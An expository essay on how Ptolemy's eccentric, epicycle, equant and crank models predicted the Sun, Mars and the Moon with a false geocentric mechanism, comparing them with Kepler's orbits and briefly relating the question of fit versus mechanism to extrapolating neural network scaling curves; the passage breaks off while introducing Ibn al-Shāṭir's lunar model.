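# How Ptolemy's epicycle models predicted the planets with a false mechanism, and whether neural scaling curves carry the same risk

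## What a planetary model had to predict

Around AD 150 the Alexandrian astronomer Claudius Ptolemy set out geometrical models in *The Almagest* for calculating the positions of the Sun, the Moon and the five planets visible to the naked eye on any date. In these models the Earth is motionless at the centre, and everything else moves around it on combinations of circles. Astronomers used them, with corrections, until the sixteenth century, and the predictions were good enough for most purposes. But the mechanism was false, because the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. Philosophers and historians have argued ever since about what the success of such a model proves. A similar question now arises in artificial intelligence, where researchers fit curves to the performance of neural networks and extrapolate them without an agreed explanation of the curves' shape.

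### The planets to the naked eye

Every night the whole sky appears to turn from east to west. The Sun, Moon and planets also drift slowly against the stars, mostly eastward, and all of them stay close to the ecliptic, the Sun's yearly path through the stars. A planet's longitude is its position along the ecliptic, measured in degrees from the Sun's position at the spring equinox. Each degree (°) has 60 arcminutes (′).

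The Moon's width, about half a degree (30′), is a convenient unit for measuring motion against the stars. According to the textbook chapter *The Ptolemaic universe*, Hipparchus of Rhodes, the leading astronomer of the second century BC, put the Moon's apparent radius at a little under 17′, which makes the disc about 33′ wide. The Sun moves 59′ a day, nearly two Moon widths, and Mars averages 31′ a day, about one Moon width. The Moon moves by its own width in roughly an hour.

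Mars seldom moves at its average speed. It usually moves eastward against the stars, but at times it slows, stops and moves westward for some weeks before stopping again and resuming its eastward course. Astronomers call the westward movement retrograde motion. Penn State's *Naked Eye Observations* gives an example from 2003, when Mars reversed around July 30. Jupiter and Saturn behave in the same way. For all three planets, retrograde motion always occurs around opposition, when the planet is opposite the Sun in the sky, rises near sunset and is at its brightest, as the Astronomical League (2024) notes for Mars. Venus and Mercury also reverse, but they move from one side of the Sun to the other and never appear more than about 47° and 29° from it, respectively.

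The loops vary, and so do the gaps between them. *Opposition of Mars Details* puts Mars's backward run at 74 days, plus or minus ten, and the interval between oppositions at about 780 days, plus or minus a month. On average, each loop falls about 49° further along the ecliptic than the one before. Brightness also varies, because the distance between Earth and Mars at opposition ranges from 55.7 to 101.4 million kilometres. Mars is nearly five times brighter at its closest oppositions than at its most distant ones, according to the website Naked Eye Planets.

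Ptolemy identified two irregularities in each planet's motion. One depends on the planet's position relative to the Sun and produces the loops. The other depends on where the planet is in the zodiac and makes the loops vary in width and spacing. Observers see only the combined effect, and Ptolemy complained that the two were very hard to separate. Reversals of direction were the most striking events in the record, but they were of limited help because a planet about to reverse hardly moves for many days, so no one can say exactly when it stopped. Hipparchus had only organized the planetary observations and shown that the models of his day disagreed with them.

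### Eccentric, deferent and epicycle

The Sun was the easier case because it never reverses and only its speed varies. Hipparchus counted 94½ days from the spring equinox to the summer solstice and 92½ days from there to the autumn equinox, so the Sun spent 187 days on one half of the ecliptic and only about 178 on the other. Greek astronomers held that heavenly bodies move in circles at a constant rate. To reconcile this with the unequal seasons, Hipparchus used an eccentric, a circle centred away from the Earth. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 5* (2024) compares it to a racetrack on which a car moves at a steady speed but appears faster on the near side to someone standing off-centre inside the track.

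Two season lengths are enough to fix the circle. At its average rate the Sun covers 93°9′ of the circle in spring and 91°11′ in summer. That makes 184°20′, while an observer on the Earth sees the Sun cover exactly 180°. The line through the Earth that joins the two equinoxes must therefore cut the circle into unequal parts, and the centre must lie off that line, towards the summer solstice, by the sine of half the excess: sin 2°10′, or 0.038 of the radius. Half the difference between spring and summer gives a displacement towards the spring equinox of sin 0°59′, or 0.017. By Pythagoras's theorem,

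√(0.038² + 0.017²) ≈ 0.042,

which is about 1/24 of the radius. The Sun's farthest point from the Earth, its apogee, comes out at longitude 65½°. With these two numbers and the length of the year, the model yields the Sun's longitude for any day. The Sun runs ahead of a perfectly uniform motion, or falls behind it, by at most 2°23′, a little over four Moon widths.

An eccentric of this kind can make a planet seem to slow down but not to go backwards, because the planet keeps travelling the same way round a circle with the observer inside it. The Greeks needed two circles to produce the loops. The planet travels around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger one, the deferent. When the planet is on the outer side of the epicycle, the two motions add up and it moves quickly eastward. On the inner side they oppose each other, and if the planet moves faster on the epicycle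 than the deferent carries it forward, an observer sees it go backwards. The planet is then also nearest to the Earth, which fits the observation that it is brightest in the middle of the loop. Apollonius of Perga, who worked around 200 BC, already understood the device in full generality, according to *From Aristarchus to Diophantus*.

If the deferent is centred on the Earth and both motions are uniform, every loop is the same size and the loops are evenly spaced. Real loops vary in size and spacing, so the next step is to make the deferent eccentric, with its centre away from the Earth. Diagonal Argument compares this to trees of equal size around the rim of a circular lawn, which look unequal and unevenly spaced to anyone standing away from the middle. The eccentric deferent therefore accounts for the irregularity that depends on the planet's position in the zodiac, while the epicycle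 accounts for the one that follows the Sun.

For Mars this is still not quite enough. Jones and Carman (2020) explain in *Instruments — Observations — Theories* that a displacement that reproduces the lengths of the backward runs puts the loops in badly wrong places, and that no single displacement gets both right. Ptolemy's remedy was the equant, an off-centre point from which the epicycle's centre appears to move at a constant angular rate.

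### Two arrangements with one path

An epicycle can also reproduce the Sun's motion exactly. Paquette (2023), in *Eccentric or Epicycle?*, credits Apollonius with first demonstrating this. The argument requires only two arrows, laid head to tail from the Earth to the Sun.

In the eccentric model a short arrow runs from the Earth to the centre of the Sun's circle. Its length is 1/24 and it never moves. A long arrow of length 1 starts from that centre and turns once a year, with the Sun at its tip. Suppose someone lays the same arrows in the opposite order. The long arrow then starts at the Earth, and its tip traces a circle around the Earth, which is a deferent. The short arrow starts from the moving tip and goes on pointing in its old direction. Relative to the long arrow, it turns backwards once a year, so the Sun at its end travels round a small circle of radius 1/24, which is an epicycle.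 If **e** stands for the short arrow and **R**(*t*) for the long one at time *t*, the whole proof is

**e** + **R**(*t*) = **R**(*t*) + **e**.

Adding the arrows in either order gives the same endpoint, so the two models put the Sun at the same point at every moment.

Ptolemy proved this with a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are the two copies of each arrow, and then did the calculation with both models. When the Sun has moved 30° from its apogee at the uniform rate, both models place it 1°9′ short of that, at 28°51′. They also give the same distances, so no measurement of the Sun's position, apparent size or brightness could favour one model over the other. Ptolemy also showed that changing the size of the eccentric circle does not alter any predicted longitude as long as the ratio of 1/24 stays the same, so longitudes alone cannot determine the size of the circles.

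The short arrow can also move. The place in the zodiac where the Moon moves fastest shifts from month to month. Boccaletti (2001), in *From the Epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's Ellipse*, reports that Hipparchus matched this shift with an eccentric circle whose centre goes round the Earth in nearly nine years. An epicycle with a suitable period gives the Moon the same path.

Astronomers who wanted to choose between the eccentric and the epicycle had to do so on other grounds, and they disagreed. Ptolemy thought it more reasonable to use the eccentric for the Sun because it is simpler, with one motion instead of two. *From Aristarchus to Diophantus* records that Theon of Smyrna, a writer on mathematics and astronomy, considered the epicycle more "according to nature", and that Hipparchus supposedly preferred it as his own.

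### Fit, extrapolation and mechanism

A model's fit is its agreement with the data used to set its adjustable parameters. Hipparchus's solar model fits the lengths of spring and summer exactly because he had two numbers to adjust and two lengths to match. The model also gives 88⅛ days for autumn and 90⅛ for winter. The length of the year had already fixed their sum, so the model predicted only how that sum was divided between the two seasons.

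Extrapolation means prediction outside the range of those data, where errors too small to see within the range can grow large. Ptolemy warned that the record of planetary observations was short and therefore "furnishes an unsure prediction over long periods". His own solar theory had this problem. He kept Hipparchus's value for the year, which *The Ptolemaic universe* puts at about 6½ minutes too long. As a result, the predicted Sun falls behind the real one by less than 3′ in ten years but by some 27′, most of the Moon's width, in a century, and the gap keeps widening. He also found the Sun's apogee just where Hipparchus had found it three centuries earlier and took it to be fixed, although it had moved from about 66° to about 70°. That mistake displaces the Sun by at most about 11′, which would have been easy to miss.

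A model can fit and extrapolate well without capturing the mechanism, meaning the real arrangement and causes that produce the observations. The eccentric and the epicycle extrapolate the Sun's motion equally well because they produce the same motion. At most one of them could have been the true arrangement, and neither was, because the Earth moves around the Sun. Ptolemy assumed in a later work, the *Planetary Hypotheses*, that his geometrical devices actually exist in the heavens. Boccaletti's view that the Greeks gave up any serious search for causes and aimed only to describe is therefore too strong for Ptolemy.

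Some arithmetic in *The Almagest* makes it plain what a mechanism adds. Leaving aside small remainders, Ptolemy gives these counts for the three outer planets:

| Planet | Years | Circuits of the ecliptic | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 79 | 42 | 37 |
| Jupiter | 71 | 6 | 65 |
| Saturn | 59 | 2 | 57 |

In each row, the circuits and the loops add up to the number of years. Ptolemy had to build this relation into his epicycles, with no reason why it should hold for all three planets. If the Earth moves, the relation needs no separate assumption. Mars appears to run backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it, and the Earth overtakes it 37 times while completing 79 orbits to Mars's 42. *A Modern Almagest* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) identifies an outer planet's deferent with the planet's orbit round the Sun, and its epicycle with the Earth's orbit. If that is right, Ptolemy's circles described part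 of the real mechanism but assigned it to the wrong bodies.

The modern counterpart concerns neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that uses a very large number of adjustable parameters, often billions, to turn an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into a prediction, such as the next word. Training gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions on a body of example data. The loss measures how bad the predictions are, so lower is better. Researchers can train a series of networks, each with more parameters, data or computation than the last, and plot the loss against the quantity they increased. The resulting relation is called a scaling curve, and it often follows a simple formula over a wide range. The largest training runs are extremely expensive, so developers fit this formula to small, cheap networks and extrapolate it to estimate how well a network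 many times larger will do before they pay to train it. An account of the mechanism would have to explain why the loss falls at the rate it does.

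## Ptolemy's model of Mars

Mars was harder for ancient astronomers to model than Jupiter or Saturn. Its orbit is more off-centre than theirs and it comes closer to the Earth, so its loops vary more and a model's errors are easier to see. Given the Sun's motion, Ptolemy could still describe the motion of Mars with only five numbers: the size of the epicycle, the displacement of the deferent, the direction of that displacement, and the rate and starting position of the epicycle's centre.

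### The parts of the model

Ptolemy could not measure the distances of the planets, so he gave every deferent a radius of 60 units and expressed the other lengths in the same units. Duke's *Indian Planetary Theories and Greek Astronomy* lists the *Almagest*'s values for Mars. The epicycle's radius is 39½ units. The Earth, the deferent's centre and the equant lie in that order on a straight line, each 6 units from the next. The line points towards the deferent's apogee, at longitude 115°30′, where the epicycle's centre is 66 units from the Earth. At the perigee, on the opposite side, it is 54 units away.

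The line from the equant to the epicycle's centre turns through 31.4′ every day. The equant is closer to the deferent near the apogee than near the perigee, so the same angle spans a shorter stretch of the circle near the apogee. The epicycle's centre therefore moves more slowly at apogee than at perigee, and its changing distance from the Earth makes the difference appear larger.

Mars moves around the epicycle at a constant rate. The line from the epicycle's centre to Mars always points in the same direction as the line from the Earth to the mean Sun, an imaginary Sun that moves along the ecliptic at a constant rate. Jones and Duke, in *Ptolemy's Planetary Mean Motions Revisited*, state the same rule as a sum of rates: the epicycle centre's rate plus Mars's rate on the epicycle equals the Sun's mean rate.

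Many ancient astronomers disliked the equant because, according to Diagonal Argument, it looked like cheating on the rule of uniform circular motion. In the fourteenth century Ibn al-Shāṭir replaced the equant with an extra small epicycle, and Copernicus later used the same device. Ptolemy himself gave little justification. For the outer planets he worked out the distance from the Earth to the equant and then put the deferent's centre halfway along it, without explaining why.

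Most historians credit Ptolemy with inventing the equant, though no solid evidence settles the matter. An Indian astronomical text from around AD 500, discussed in *The equant in India redux* (Duke, 2020), complicates the question. It gives a four-step recipe for planetary longitudes that is not directly geometrical. When Duke expanded the recipe and the equant model in powers of the displacement and the epicycle's radius, they agreed exactly up to the second power. But nothing else in ancient Indian astronomy suggests contact with *The Almagest*. Someone could follow the recipe and get nearly Ptolemy's results without picturing an equant.

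### One longitude worked out

Suppose that on some date the line from the equant to the epicycle's centre points to longitude 205°30′, 90° past the apogee, and the mean Sun is at 325°30′, 210° past the apogee. Three arrows laid head to tail lead from the Earth to Mars. We can write each arrow as two numbers, its length in the direction of the apogee and its length in the direction 90° further along the ecliptic.

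- From the Earth to the equant: (12, 0).
- From the equant to the epicycle's centre: (0, 59.70). This arrow stands at right angles to the line through the Earth and the equant. The deferent's centre is 6 units from the equant and 60 from the epicycle's centre, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the arrow a length of √(60² − 6²) = 59.70.
- From the epicycle's centre to Mars: (39.5 cos 210°, 39.5 sin 210°) = (−34.21, −19.75).

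The sum is (−22.21, 39.95). Seen from the Earth, Mars is therefore 180° − arctan(39.95/22.21) = 119°4′ past the apogee. Its longitude is 115°30′ + 119°4′ = 234°34′.

On other dates, the second arrow makes a different angle α with the direction of the apogee, and its length is √(60² − 6² sin² α) − 6 cos α. The rest of the calculation is the same.

Ptolemy used tables, and he treated the longitude as the uniformly growing angle plus two corrections. In the example, the off-centre deferent takes away 11°22′ and the epicycle adds 40°26′:

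205°30′ − 11°22′ + 40°26′ = 234°34′.

As Duke explains, the deferent's correction depends on one angle, so it fits in one column. The epicycle's correction depends on two angles and would have needed an inconveniently large table, so Ptolemy instead used a few extra columns and a rule for interpolating between them.

### The spacing and length of the loops

A plain eccentric model does without the equant. Its deferent is centred 12 units from the Earth, and the epicycle moves uniformly around that centre. On the date in the example, this model puts Mars at 234°23′, only 11′ from the equant model's position. The two models differ much more at Mars's retrograde loops.

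The spacing of the loops depends on how fast the epicycle's centre appears to move along the ecliptic. In the plain eccentric model, its apparent speed is 60/72 = 0.83 times the average at apogee and 60/48 = 1.25 times the average at perigee. In the equant model, the speeds are 54/66 = 0.82 and 66/54 = 1.22 times the average. Both models therefore correctly put the loops close together near apogee and far apart near perigee, in almost the same places.

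The length of a loop depends on two other things: how far away Mars is, and how much of its backward motion the deferent cancels. In the middle of a loop the epicycle carries Mars backwards by 0.68 units a day while the deferent carries it forwards. Working through both models for loops centred exactly on the apogee and the perigee gives these values:

| Model and place | Distance of Mars (units) | Forward speed of epicycle's centre (units a day) | Backward speed of Mars in mid-loop | Length of backward run |
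|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain eccentric, apogee | 32.5 | 0.55 | 0.23° a day | 11° |
| Equant, apogee | 26.5 | 0.49 | 0.40° a day | 20° |
| Plain eccentric, perigee | 8.5 | 0.55 | 0.88° a day | 32° |
| Equant, perigee | 14.5 | 0.60 | 0.30° a day | 11° |

The plain eccentric produces its longest loop at perigee, where Mars comes very close to the Earth. With the equant, Mars stays farther away at perigee, and the epicycle's centre moves faster there, which cancels more of the backward motion. The perigee loop becomes the shortest, as it is in the real sky. In the equant model, Mars moves backward for about 62 days at perigee and 82 at apogee, within a few days of the real durations.

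The comparison of the loops with equal trees around a lawn, seen from off-centre, leaves out this change of speed. By that comparison, nearer loops should look larger, but Mars's nearest loops are its shortest. With a plain eccentric, the apogee loop could be the longer one only if the circle's centre were on the other side of the Earth, and then the loops would be closest together where they are really farthest apart. Evans (1984), in *On the function and the probable origin of Ptolemy's equant*, used Mars's retrograde arcs to show that the model needs both the equant and the eccentric deferent. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, likewise say that the plain eccentric gets the time and place of the loops right but their size wrong, with errors of several degrees near the apogee and the perigee.

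### From Kepler's orbits to Ptolemy's circles

In 1609 Johannes Kepler published the description of Mars's motion that astronomers still use as a first approximation. Mars moves on an ellipse. An ellipse has two foci, points on its long axis at equal distances from the centre, and the Sun is at one of them. The line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times, a rule called the area law. The eccentricity *e* is the distance from the centre to a focus divided by half the ellipse's length, and for Mars it is 0.0934. Mars is nearest the Sun at perihelion and farthest from it at aphelion.

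Christián Carman and Gonzalo Recio showed in 2019 how to turn Kepler's arrangement into Ptolemy's by a series of small changes. Díez and colleagues condense the transformation into six steps:

| Step | Change | Does Mars's predicted longitude change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace Mars's area law with an equant at the empty focus | Yes |
| 2 | Replace Mars's ellipse with a circle | Yes |
| 3 | Make both changes to the Earth's orbit | Yes |
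| 4 | Hold the Earth still and let the Sun move | No |
| 5 | Reorder the arrows so that the Sun's circle becomes an epicycle | No |
| 6 | Make the motion on the epicycle uniform about its centre and adjust the deferent to suit | Yes |

Step 1 changes little because the equant is a good substitute for the area law. Let *r* be Mars's distance from the Sun and *ρ* its distance from the empty focus. Under the area law, the planet's angular speed around the Sun is a constant divided by *r*². If Mars instead turns uniformly about the empty focus, the speed is proportional to *ρr*/*r*². On an ellipse, *r* and *ρ* add up to a constant length, so when one grows the other shrinks, and for Mars their product varies by less than 1%. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 4* (2024) sets the two rules to agree at aphelion, at 158.9° a year, and they then also agree at perihelion, at 230.8°. A quarter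 of the way round, the equant gives 194.8° and the area law 193.2°.

Step 2 is also a small change. *A Modern Almagest* notes that the Sun's displacement from an orbit's centre is proportional to *e*, while the flattening of the orbit is proportional to *e*². Mars's ellipse is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, but the Sun lies more than 9% of the half-length from its centre. A model with the right displacement and a circular orbit would therefore be far more accurate than one with the right oval and no displacement. The Earth's orbit has an eccentricity of only 0.017, so step 3 makes even less difference.

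Steps 4 and 5 remove the Earth's motion from the model without changing any prediction. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of the arrow from the Earth to the Sun and the arrow from the Sun to Mars. If the Earth–Sun arrow comes first, the Sun circles the Earth and carries Mars's orbit along with it. If the Sun–Mars arrow comes first, it starts at the Earth and traces the deferent, while the Earth–Sun arrow starts at its tip and traces the epicycle. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 3* (2024) notes that the arrows add up to the same position whatever ovals they trace. The line from the epicycle's centre to Mars must always point in the same direction as the line from the Earth to the Sun, because it is the same arrow with a different starting point.

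### The Earth's orbit inside the epicycle

If the epicycle is the Earth's orbit, its size relative to the deferent should equal the size of the Earth's orbit relative to Mars's. Ptolemy's ratio is 39.5/60 = 0.658, and the modern one is 1/1.524 = 0.656. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (Rushkin, 2015) makes the same comparison with the ratios inverted. Ptolemy's numbers then put Mars 1.519 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun, compared with a true average of 1.524 AU, where 1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun.

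Ptolemy's model also gives nearly correct relative distances to Mars, which he had no means of measuring. If 39.5 units stand for 1 AU, the distances of 14.5 and 26.5 units in the loop table come to 54.9 and 100.4 million kilometres. The real distances at the nearest and farthest oppositions are 55.7 and 101.4 million. Ptolemy himself used the wrong scale. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, explains that the Ptolemaic system placed Mars entirely beyond the Sun, so Mars could never come closer to Earth than 1 AU.

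Step 6 also puts a small part of the Earth's motion into the deferent. Ptolemy's epicycle arrow turns uniformly, but the real Earth–Sun arrow does not. To a good approximation, the real arrow equals a uniformly turning arrow plus a short fixed arrow whose length is twice the Earth's eccentricity. Since the order of addition does not matter, the short arrow can be added to the fixed arrow from the Earth to Mars's equant.

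Ptolemy's displacement can be checked against Duke's modern values of the orbits for the year 0. Mars's own contribution is 2 × 0.093 × 1.524 = 0.283 AU, towards longitude 119.2°. The Earth's is 2 × 0.017 = 0.034 AU, towards 68.6°. Added as vectors, they make 0.306 AU towards 114.3°. On a scale where Mars's average distance is 60 units, that is 12.05 units, and Ptolemy had 12 units towards 115½°. Rushkin compares half of Ptolemy's displacement, 0.100 of the radius, with the eccentricity of Mars alone and counts the excess of about 6% as imprecision. Most of the excess comes from the Earth's eccentricity, which Ptolemy's model had to include in the displacement.

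### The equant compared with Kepler's laws

The remaining difference between the models can be written as a short formula. Let *M* be an angle that grows at a constant rate from zero at perihelion and completes 360° in one orbit. To second order in *e*, meaning that terms in *e*³ and higher powers are left out, Mars's angle from perihelion as seen from the Sun is:

- Kepler: *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*
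- equant: *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + *e*² sin 2*M*
- plain eccentric: *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + 2*e*² sin 2*M*

Kepler's orbit, the equant model and the plain eccentric all have the same large term, 2*e* sin *M*, which for Mars reaches 10.7°. In Kepler's orbit, half of it comes from the planet moving faster near perihelion, and half from the planet being closer to the Sun there, which makes it appear faster as seen from the Sun. The equant model divides the effect in the same way. In a plain eccentric the planet's speed is constant, so distance must account for the whole effect, and the displacement must be twice as large as in the other two.

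The models first differ in the last term. The equant falls short of Kepler's value by (1/4)*e*² sin 2*M*, which for Mars is at most 7.5′, and the plain eccentric exceeds it by (3/4)*e*² sin 2*M*, at most about 22′. Both errors are largest at the octants, where *M* is 45° from perihelion or aphelion. An error of 8′ at the octants later led Kepler to abandon the circle.

The errors look larger from the Earth than from the Sun, at least around opposition, because the Earth is then closer to Mars. If Mars is *r* AU from the Sun and the Earth is directly between them at 1 AU, a small sideways error in Mars's position looks *r*/(*r* − 1) times as large from the Earth as from the Sun. At an octant near perihelion, *r* is about 1.43 and the factor is 3.3. The equant's error of 7.5′ becomes about 25′, nearly the width of the Moon, and the plain eccentric's error of 22′ becomes about 1¼°.

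That is still much less than the error in the plain eccentric's loops. At the perigee it makes Mars run back 16° on either side of opposition instead of less than 6°, an error of ten degrees. Most of this comes from distance. Fitzpatrick (2010), in *Model of Ptolemy*, derives the distance from the Sun for an equant orbit as a fraction of its average:

1 − *e* cos *M* + (3/2)*e*² sin² *M*.

The expression for Kepler's orbit is the same except that it has *e*² in place of (3/2)*e*², so the equant's distances are off by less than half a percent. In the plain eccentric, the middle term is 2*e* cos *M*, so its distances are off by more than 9% of the average at perihelion and aphelion, where its directions from the Sun are exactly right.

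Rushkin argues that Ptolemy could have done better by dividing the 12 units unequally. If *a* is the distance from the Earth to the deferent's centre and *b* the distance from there to the equant, both as fractions of the radius, the last term of the formula becomes ½*a*(*a* + *b*) sin 2*M*. Setting *a* = (5/4)*e* and *b* = (3/4)*e* matches Kepler's expression to second order. Rushkin concludes that this 5 to 3 ratio would have made the model substantially more precise and might have delayed its rejection.

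For Mars this is doubtful. The lengths of the loops depend on distance and were easy to observe, but Rushkin compares only angles, on the ground that Ptolemy could not observe distances. A 5-to-3 division puts the deferent's centre 7.5 units from the Earth and the equant 4.5 beyond it, which lengthens the backward run at perigee from 11° to 15°. Mars would then be about 2° out of place at the ends of that run, a much larger error than the 25′ the division removes elsewhere. Ptolemy's unexplained halving was therefore the better choice for an observer on the Earth. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) describes the same choice from the Sun's point of view. With a circular orbit, no division gives both the best directions, which require a 5-to-3 division, and the best distances, which require an equal one.

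The equant is even closer to modern physics than the angles suggest. *Had the planet Mars not existed*, a paper written for physics undergraduates, shows that if terms beyond the first power of *e* are left out, a planet in equant motion obeys the area law and accelerates towards the Sun in inverse proportion to the square of its distance, as Newton's law of gravitation requires. Ptolemy had no notion of such a force, but his geometrical rule differs from its effects only by terms in *e*², which is very small for most planets.

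### Structural error and parameter error

The size of the error in Ptolemy's model of Mars depends on which kind of error is meant. Structural error remains even when a model has its best possible parameters. Parameter error comes from badly chosen or outdated values, and better values remove it without changing the model's design. Historians have disagreed about how much of the error for Mars was of each kind.

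In 2001 James Voelkel and Owen Gingerich calculated the errors that a Ptolemaic model of Mars with the best modern parameters would have made between 1580 and 1596. The errors peaked at almost 5° when an opposition fell close to the perigee, which happens about every 32 years. Tycho Brahe found that tables in use at the time were off by four to five degrees at such an opposition in 1593. Gingerich blames the treatment of the Earth's orbit. Ptolemy gave the epicycle uniform motion about its centre, and Copernicus kept the Earth's speed constant when he turned the epicycle into the Earth's orbit. In Gingerich's account, the large errors vanished only when Kepler let the Earth's speed vary and moved the centre of its orbit halfway back towards the Sun. If he is right, nearly all of the 5° error came from the model's structure rather than its parameters.

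Carman and Recio took their orbital values from the same handbook and followed what they understood to be the same procedure, but never found an error as large as 1°. Seen from the Sun, Mars's aphelion in that period lay at longitude 148.33°. In a Ptolemaic model the deferent has to account for the Earth's eccentricity, as in step 6, and this moves the apogee to 143.28°. When Carman and Recio left the apogee at 148.33°, they obtained exactly the error curve that Voelkel and Gingerich had published, so they suspect that the earlier calculation omitted this correction.

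A rough calculation supports them. Near perihelion, moving the apogee by 5° shifts Mars's direction as seen from the Sun by about 21% as much, or 1.05°. The Earth is then so close to Mars that the shift looks 3.7 times as large from Earth, or 3.9°. A misplaced apogee can therefore produce about four of the five degrees of error at the oppositions where the error peaks. Roughly half of the remaining degree comes from using circles and equants in place of Kepler's ellipses and area law, and half from the uniform motion on the epicycle.

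The best possible version of Ptolemy's model would therefore always have predicted Mars's position to within two Moon widths. A better value for the apogee alone would have removed most of the famous five-degree error, even with the Earth still motionless at the centre.

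## Where Ptolemy's models failed: the Moon's distance and Mercury

Ptolemy designed his model of Mars to predict longitudes, and its relative distances came out nearly right as well. But his lunar model gives good longitudes and badly wrong distances. His model of Mercury is the most complicated of the planetary models and the least accurate.

### A crank for the Moon

The Moon, unlike the planets, really does go around the Earth, and it never runs backwards against the stars. Its speed varies, however, and Hipparchus accounted for that with an epicycle on a deferent centred on the Earth. In Ptolemy's figures the deferent has a radius of 60 units and the epicycle 5¼, so the epicycle can put the Moon ahead of its average motion, or behind it, by at most

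arcsin(5.25/60) = 5°1′.

Hipparchus took his numbers from lunar eclipses, which happen only at full moon, and the model works well at full and new moon. Ptolemy reports in *The Almagest* that it fails near the half moons, where he found the Moon 7°40′ from its average position, more than five Moon widths beyond what the epicycle allows.

An epicycle of fixed size looks larger when it is closer. To span 7°40′ on either side of its centre, an epicycle with a radius of 5¼ units must be 5.25/sin 7°40′ = 39.4 units away. Ptolemy therefore needed the epicycle to be 60 units from the Earth at new and full moon but only 39.4 at half moon. He reduced the deferent's radius to 49.7 units, put its centre 10.3 units from the Earth, and made that centre travel around the Earth on a small circle of the kind Gingerich calls a crank.

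Each day the crank turns 11°9′ westward, while the epicycle's centre moves 13°14′ eastward as seen from the Earth, so the angle between them grows by 24°23′, twice the Moon's daily gain on the Sun. At every new and full moon the crank and the epicycle's centre therefore lie in the same direction from the Earth, and the lengths add up to 60 units. At every half moon they lie in opposite directions, and the difference is 39.4 units.

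Astronomers call the irregularity Ptolemy captured this way the evection. It arises because the Sun's gravity disturbs the Moon's orbit, so the Sun appears in the lunar model with good reason, as Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 9* (2025) remarks. Ptolemy still found errors at the octants, midway between the half moons and the new or full moon. He removed them by shifting the point on the epicycle from which he counted the Moon's motion, but this made that motion uneven.

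*Models and Precision* (Britton, 1992) compares Ptolemy's lunar model with modern theory. At the octants the evection is 1°16′, and Ptolemy's equivalent is 1°17′. During eclipses the typical error in the Moon's position relative to the Sun is about 10′, a third of the Moon's width, and most of that comes from the solar model. The largest omission is an irregularity called the variation, which vanishes at new, full and half moon but reaches 39½′ at the octants. A single ancient observation there was uncertain by about 30′, so Ptolemy would have had trouble detecting the variation.

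Britton attributes the remaining errors almost entirely to the model's structure. The parameters are more accurate than the method Ptolemy describes would explain. If Ptolemy had derived the epicycle radius from one set of eclipses, as he describes, it would typically have been about five times further from the best value than his was. Britton concludes that Ptolemy averaged many more observations than he reported.

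### The Moon's distance

When Ptolemy brought the epicycle closer at half moon, he brought the Moon closer too. The Moon is farthest from the Earth when the crank, the deferent's radius and the epicycle's radius all point the same way, and nearest when the crank and the epicycle both work against the deferent:

- greatest distance: 49.7 + 10.3 + 5.25 = 65.2 units
- least distance: 49.7 − 10.3 − 5.25 = 34.1 units

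In Ptolemy's model, the Moon's greatest distance is 1.9 times its least distance. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, so the Moon's width should nearly double, but it actually varies by no more than 14%. Ptolemy calculated from two old eclipses that the Moon is 31⅓′ wide at its greatest distance. At the least distance in his model it would be 60′ wide, and some half moons would look nearly twice as wide as some full moons. Anyone who watched the sky for a few months could see that this does not happen. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 9* notes that Ptolemy does not mention the discrepancy.

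Ptolemy used the model's distances as well as its directions, so he can't be excused on the grounds that he regarded it only as a device for calculating directions. *Rounding numbers* (Carman, 2009) describes how he converted the distances into Earth radii with an observation from October 135, when the Moon was near half. The method relies on parallax, the shift in the Moon's apparent position that occurs because the observer stands on the Earth's surface and not at its centre. Ptolemy took the parallax to be 1°7′, the difference between the direction he observed and the direction his theory gave. That put the Moon 39¾ Earth radii away when the model put it at 40.4 units. One unit was therefore slightly less than one Earth radius, and the Moon's distance in the model ranged from about 64 Earth radii down to about 33½.

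The Moon's average distance is about 60 Earth radii, at which the parallax in that part of the sky would have been only 44′. Ptolemy's parallax was half as large again, and this error hid the fault in his model, which put the half moon too close to the Earth. With the correct parallax, 40.4 units would have equaled about 60 Earth radii, and the Moon's average distance at full moon would have come out at 89 Earth radii. Instead, the two errors nearly canceled, and he got 59 Earth radii for the full moon, which is nearly right.

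Eclipses could not easily expose the fault either, because they occur at new and full moon, when the model is most accurate in both distance and longitude. At those phases the crank holds the epicycle at its greatest distance from Earth, and the Moon's distance varies only between about 54 and 64 Earth radii.

Ptolemy used these numbers to work out the dimensions of the cosmos. From the Moon's greatest distance and the size of the Earth's shadow, he calculated a distance to the Sun of 1,210 Earth radii, which *The Ptolemaic universe* describes as about 19 times too small. In the *Planetary Hypotheses* he packed the planets' spheres together without gaps, so Mercury's least distance had to equal the Moon's greatest, 64 Earth radii. From there, he used the proportions of his models for Mercury and Venus to calculate Venus's greatest distance as 1,079 Earth radii. His separate calculation put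 the Sun's least distance at 1,160, only about 7% more. The two results must have seemed to support each other, although both were far too small. According to Carman, most historians suspect that Ptolemy selected his data to obtain the agreement.

### The same longitudes with better distances

The Moon's maximum displacement depends only on the ratio of the epicycle's radius to the epicycle's distance from Earth. Ptolemy increased this ratio at half moon by bringing the epicycle closer to Earth. Ibn al-Shāṭir of Damascus instead kept the distance the same and enlarged the epicycle.

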